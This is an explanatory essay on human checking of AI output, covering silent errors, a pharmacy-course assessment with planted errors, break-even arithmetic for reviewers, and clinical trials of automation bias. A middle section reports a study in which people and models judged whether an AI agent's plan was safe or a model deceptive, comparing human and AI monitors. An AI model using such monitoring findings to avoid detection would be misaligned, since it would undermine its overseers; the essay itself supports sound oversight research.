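People often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, possibly because they expect it to be perfect. Silent errors should lead a student to overestimate an aid's reliability, because she cannot count the errors she missed. At the end of a test, a teacher could ask each student how many answers she thinks were wrong, including any she didn't find. A student who marks five errors and guesses that there were five probably thinks she caught them all.

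Noticing that a tool has become worse is even harder. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026) in which 60 people used aids that were initially 75% or 90% reliable. The aids' reliability then fell by 0%, 5% or 10% without warning, and the analysis tracks whether people had reported a problem after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 trials.

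Chance makes it difficult to notice a change in reliability, even for somebody who catches every error. An aid that is still 90% reliable has about a 7% chance of making at least 15 errors in 100 trials, and 15 is the number expected from an aid that is 85% reliable. If a chatbot's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a student would have to check roughly 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A teacher should not expect students to notice such a change from their own use.

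### An assessment for one course

For a class of 30 pharmacy students, a teacher could combine three measurements. The first uses unannounced errors. Students know some will appear during the term, but not when.

| | Material for each student | What students know | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coursework over ten weeks | 50 AI drafts of treatment plans, two with planted errors | Some drafts this term will contain errors | Whether they check during ordinary work |
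| Test at the end of term | 48 answers, 12 wrong | The test contains errors | Whether they can find errors when looking |
| Retest three months later | 24 answers, three with familiar kinds of error and three with new kinds | The test contains errors | What they remember and can apply to new errors |

In the coursework, students must produce a safe plan for a simulated patient, and the teacher records whether the error is still in each student's final version. Two errors reveal almost nothing about one student, but the class as a whole has 60 chances to catch an error, so its catch rate can be estimated with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at best.

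The teacher can then compare the share of errors students catch in coursework with the share they catch in the test. If the class catches 80% in the test but only 40% in coursework, students can find errors but often don't look. If both rates are low, they probably lack subject knowledge or a good way of checking. The comparison is fair only if the errors are equally hard to catch, so half the class should get set A in coursework and set B in the test, and the other half the reverse.

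Giving a student who missed an error a similar problem without the AI's answer can show whether they knew enough to catch it, as it can after a failed reliance drill. Even AI models that can do a calculation correctly may not notice a mistake in it. GPT-6 Luna included the distance correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that left it out.

For the retest, the teacher can borrow new kinds of error from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which planted errors in research papers. Some of the errors changed a number in the summary to contradict the results, and others made a claim stronger than the results supported. A pharmacy version might recommend a drug that did no better than a placebo in the trial's own table.

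A good retest result doesn't prove that the practice worked, because the students have also had three more months of classes. The teacher could let half of the class practise in the first term and the other half after the retest, then compare the two halves' retest results.

The test and retest need supervision. Five of the 12 models in Nusrat's study caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors with no more than 4% false alarms, so a take-home test might measure how well a student's chatbot finds errors.

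#### Ethical limits

The coursework involves some deception, so the limits on reliance drills apply to it too. These include getting students' consent in advance and not counting the results towards their marks. Even the announced test should not be the only basis for passing or failing a student, because the margin of error for one student is 28 points.

One of those limits, telling each student about a planted error on the day she meets it, makes the measurement less reliable, because she will probably be more suspicious afterwards and may warn her classmates. The teacher should therefore report results for first and second errors separately, although the first errors alone give only 30 chances to catch an error and a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Revealing the errors at the end of term would give a more reliable result, but some students would spend weeks believing a wrong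 dose.

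## When human checking is the right safeguard

Teaching students to catch an AI's errors makes sense only if their corrections reduce the total number of errors. A checker who wrongly rejects a right answer may replace it with a wrong one. If the AI is accurate enough, even a careful checker can add more errors than she removes.

### The break-even point

Suppose a dosing tool is wrong in 2% of its answers. A pharmacy student checking them corrects half of the errors, but she also rejects 3% of the right answers and replaces them with wrong doses. In 10,000 answers, the tool makes 200 errors and she corrects 100 of them. She also spoils 294 of the 9,800 right answers, which leaves 394 wrong answers, almost twice as many as the tool produced.

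Her checking reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

The two sides are equal when

error rate = false-alarm rate / (false-alarm rate + catch rate)

For this student that is 0.03 / 0.53, or 5.7%. Her checking improves the results only if the tool is wrong more often than that, and otherwise makes them worse. At 2%, even catching all 200 errors would not make up for the 294 she adds. To break even, she would have to cut her false alarms to about 1%.

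| False-alarm rate | Break-even error rate if she catches 50% | Break-even error rate if she catches 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 11.1% |

The example is harsh because it turns every false alarm into a wrong answer. Suppose the student looks up each dose she doubts, and the lookup gives her the right dose 90% of the time. She still misses 100 errors, fails to fix ten of those she caught, and replaces about 29 right answers with wrong ones. That leaves about 139 errors, fewer than the tool's 200. She breaks even if the lookup is right about 75% of the time. Her doubts are therefore worth checking in a reference book, even when her own guess would be worse than the tool's answer.

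The severity of the errors can also change the result. Overriding the tool from memory would still be worthwhile if the errors she removes do at least three times as much harm, on average, as the ones she adds. This might be true of a student who reliably spots tenfold overdoses and makes only minor mistakes of her own.

### Eight pathologists and a more accurate AI

A trial with lung pathologists provides real numbers for this calculation. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI's prediction and once without.

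Guo and colleagues compared each pathologist's readings of the same case with and without AI. Accuracy was 83.2% without it and 91.7% with it. In 9.1% of the 5,264 pairs, only the reading with AI was right, and in 0.6% only the reading without it was right.

However, the measure only compares pathologists with and without the AI. The published counts also allow a comparison with the AI working alone, which was right 97.7% of the time.

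| | AI wrong (120 readings) | AI right (5,144 readings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathologist right without the AI | 34 (28%) | 4,347 (85%) |
| Pathologist right with the AI | 26 (22%) | 4,800 (93%) |

With the AI's help, the pathologists were wrong in 438 readings, while the AI alone would have been wrong in 120. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 22% of the readings where the AI was wrong, and a wrong one in 6.7% of those where it was right. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong about 24% of the time before the pathologists' final diagnoses were more accurate than the AI's.

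In 324 of the 344 readings that went wrong despite a correct prediction, the pathologist also got the case wrong without the AI, so the problem was a failure to take good advice rather than a false alarm in the usual sense. The 22% is also a rough figure, because the 120 readings came from only 15 cases. The trial took place at one hospital, which had also supplied slides for training the AI, so the AI may do worse elsewhere.

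### The argument for removing the checker

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue from results like these that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make the care worse.

The main evidence in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Where people were better than the AI, combining the two improved results. Where the AI was better, adding a person made performance significantly worse than leaving the AI alone. The essay offers two explanations: deskilling, and the tendency of people, especially experts, to override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate.

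Other results support the same conclusion, including the trial in Pakistan where the model alone outscored the trained doctors using it. But most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge, and a few recent studies still found that doctors matched or beat AI. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

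*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can do better at complex medical reasoning than people with access to the same AI. It notes that the tests cover only part of what doctors do, and that many participants had never used such advanced tools. Training might therefore narrow the gap, although the doctors in Pakistan had already received some.

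The essay's conclusion is also broader than its evidence. People in these experiments can usually overrule the AI on anything, and often have only their own judgement to go on. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about narrower checks, such as having a hospital pharmacist compare every child's dose with a reference table.

### Four zones

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) consider separately for each task whether human checking is the right safeguard. Their framework has four zones, based on how accurate the AI is compared with the doctor and whether the two make different errors. Whether their errors differ matters because a doctor who makes the same mistakes as the AI will approve them, however good she is on average.

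The table crosses the two factors. The last column is an inference from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Who is more accurate | Errors | Sensible division of work | What students need to practise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Different | The person decides, and the AI points out what she may have missed | Answering first, then weighing the AI's objections |
| Person | Similar | The person works alone, since the AI adds little | The task itself, without AI |
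| AI | Different | The AI's answer stands unless the person has a specific, checkable reason to change it | Recognising the errors she is better at, and looking things up before overriding |
| AI | Similar | Something independent of both does the checking, such as a reference table, a measurement or a software test | Using that source, and accepting answers that pass |

The pathologists seem to fall mostly in the last row. Working alone, they were right in 83% of all readings but in only 28% of those where the AI was wrong, so they usually misread the cases the AI got wrong.

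The same tool can fall in different zones for different users. An experienced children's pharmacist may know where a dosing tool goes wrong, while a first-year student would miss those errors and add others. The zones also shift as models improve, so a course that trains students to overrule a tool may suit this year's version and do harm with the next.

To find out which zone a class is in, a teacher can give the students and the tool the same questions separately, then count the questions that only the students got right. As in other tests of error-catching, she should include many questions the tool is known to get wrong, along with ordinary ones.

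### Whether people keep their own judgement

It is useful that people and AI make different errors only if people still make their own judgements after seeing the AI's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 online workers, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about facts, and others asked whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers took the most common answer.

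Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%. The correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini. This is a reason to have a person, rather than a second AI, check an AI's answers.

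The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
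| Smaller parts from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people's overall accuracy rose by two points, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell by more than 14 points. Offering alternatives didn't protect people either. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another, even though the screen didn't show which answer was the top one.

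Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so they don't prove that the help caused the fall. The researchers also chose questions that models often get wrong, and the workers were not specialists, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a pharmacist would do with a tool that is right 98% of the time. But the pathologists also did worse with help. When the AI was wrong, they were right in 28% of cases working alone and 22% when they could see its prediction.

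Shi and colleagues also tested rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, such as taking the more confident one. They tried 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and pairings. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the human or AI was more accurate overall. People and AI had different strengths, but the rules didn't reliably identify which to trust on a given question.

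### Directing attention to doubtful answers

Even an imperfect signal of which answers are doubtful would help the student who catches 50% of errors and spoils 3% of right answers. Suppose it flags 2,000 of the tool's 10,000 answers, and these contain 160 of its 200 errors. The error rate among the flagged answers is 8%, above her break-even point of 5.7%. If she checks only those, she removes 80 errors and adds about 55, leaving a total of 175, compared with 394 if she checks every answer. Seeing errors more often might also make her less prone to the prevalence effect. However, the 40 errors in the unflagged answers would go unchecked.

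#### A traffic light from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their earlier trial had shown that doctors trained to use AI still follow planted errors. In the new trial, 72 doctors received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. To set their expectations, the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks. They also saw a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

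The doctors given the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Few other aids for checking AI text have worked in a randomised trial, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Because the treatment group received both signals, the trial cannot show which one helped.

The traffic light may also work less well on errors that models make on their own. The researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. Similar models are more likely to share errors that arise naturally, as the overlap between Sonnet and Gemini suggests. A green light on a shared error could make a doctor more confident in a wrong recommendation.

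#### An AI that stays silent

Another approach is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds answers that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. The AI gave a separate prediction for each disease. When it withheld one, the clinician saw a message that the model "defers to you".

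The table covers the predictions that the system marked as harmful, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI. Missed treatments, which can be the more harmful mistake in these patients, stayed as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, or that the predictions still shown drew their attention to the other diseases. Every clinician in that group had first confirmed that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the disease, so the instruction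 alone was not enough to prevent missed treatments.

A real system would probably do worse, because it would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one, along with a few right ones.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only two among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Still, practice material could easily include cases where the tool gives no answer, so that students learn to consider the missing disease themselves.

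#### Checking only the uncertain cases

Guo and colleagues propose a different way to save human attention. A pathologist would still sign off every case, but a second pathologist would not need to review cases the AI confidently predicted were cancer. In their hospital, this would have spared 172 of 250 biopsies a second review, and the AI was right about all 172. It would also have spared 225 of 271 samples examined during surgery, though the AI wrongly called two of those 225 malignant.

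These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoffs using the same patients. Even without that problem, 172 correct predictions in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.7%. The plan also depends on errors being concentrated among the cases where the AI is unsure, because cases where it is confident but wrong would get one fewer reader than they do now.

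### What law and professional rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

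None of this was in force for high-risk systems in December 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a change to the Act in July moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems for the listed uses that are already on the market by 2 December 2027 will generally be exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies them later.

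The same change weakened a duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI were AI-literate, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures that support AI literacy. One stated reason is the burden on smaller companies. Given how little AI literacy courses have been shown to improve error-catching, the weaker duty may affect safety less than it appears to.

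American medical bodies have taken positions on human checking, but these are not laws. The JAMA essay reports that the American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". Lawyers have a firmer duty. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and state courts also punish careless filings, as the fine for Stephen Aarons shows.

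#### Whether people can do what the rules ask

These rules assume that people responsible for catching errors can catch them. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. In the experiments, programmers missed most silent defects, very experienced radiologists misread over half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice, and the pathologists ended up wrong in most of the cases where the AI failed.

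Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak requirement, because warnings did not stop drivers from missing rare hazards or engineering students from accepting wrong diagnoses. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this requirement is hard to enforce. It falls mainly on the companies that supply AI, although the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting where people use it. A supplier that puts a warning in the manual still cannot give a hospital's staff enough time to check.

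A duty to check can be worth having even where it does little for accuracy, because it gives patients or clients someone to hold responsible and professionals a reason to look things up. But a hospital that counts a pharmacist's review as protection against AI errors should measure how many errors she catches and how many correct answers she changes to wrong ones. If her review adds errors overall, asking her to be more vigilant could add even more by raising her false alarms. The hospital would do better to have her check only the riskiest doses against a reference table and accept the rest without her review.
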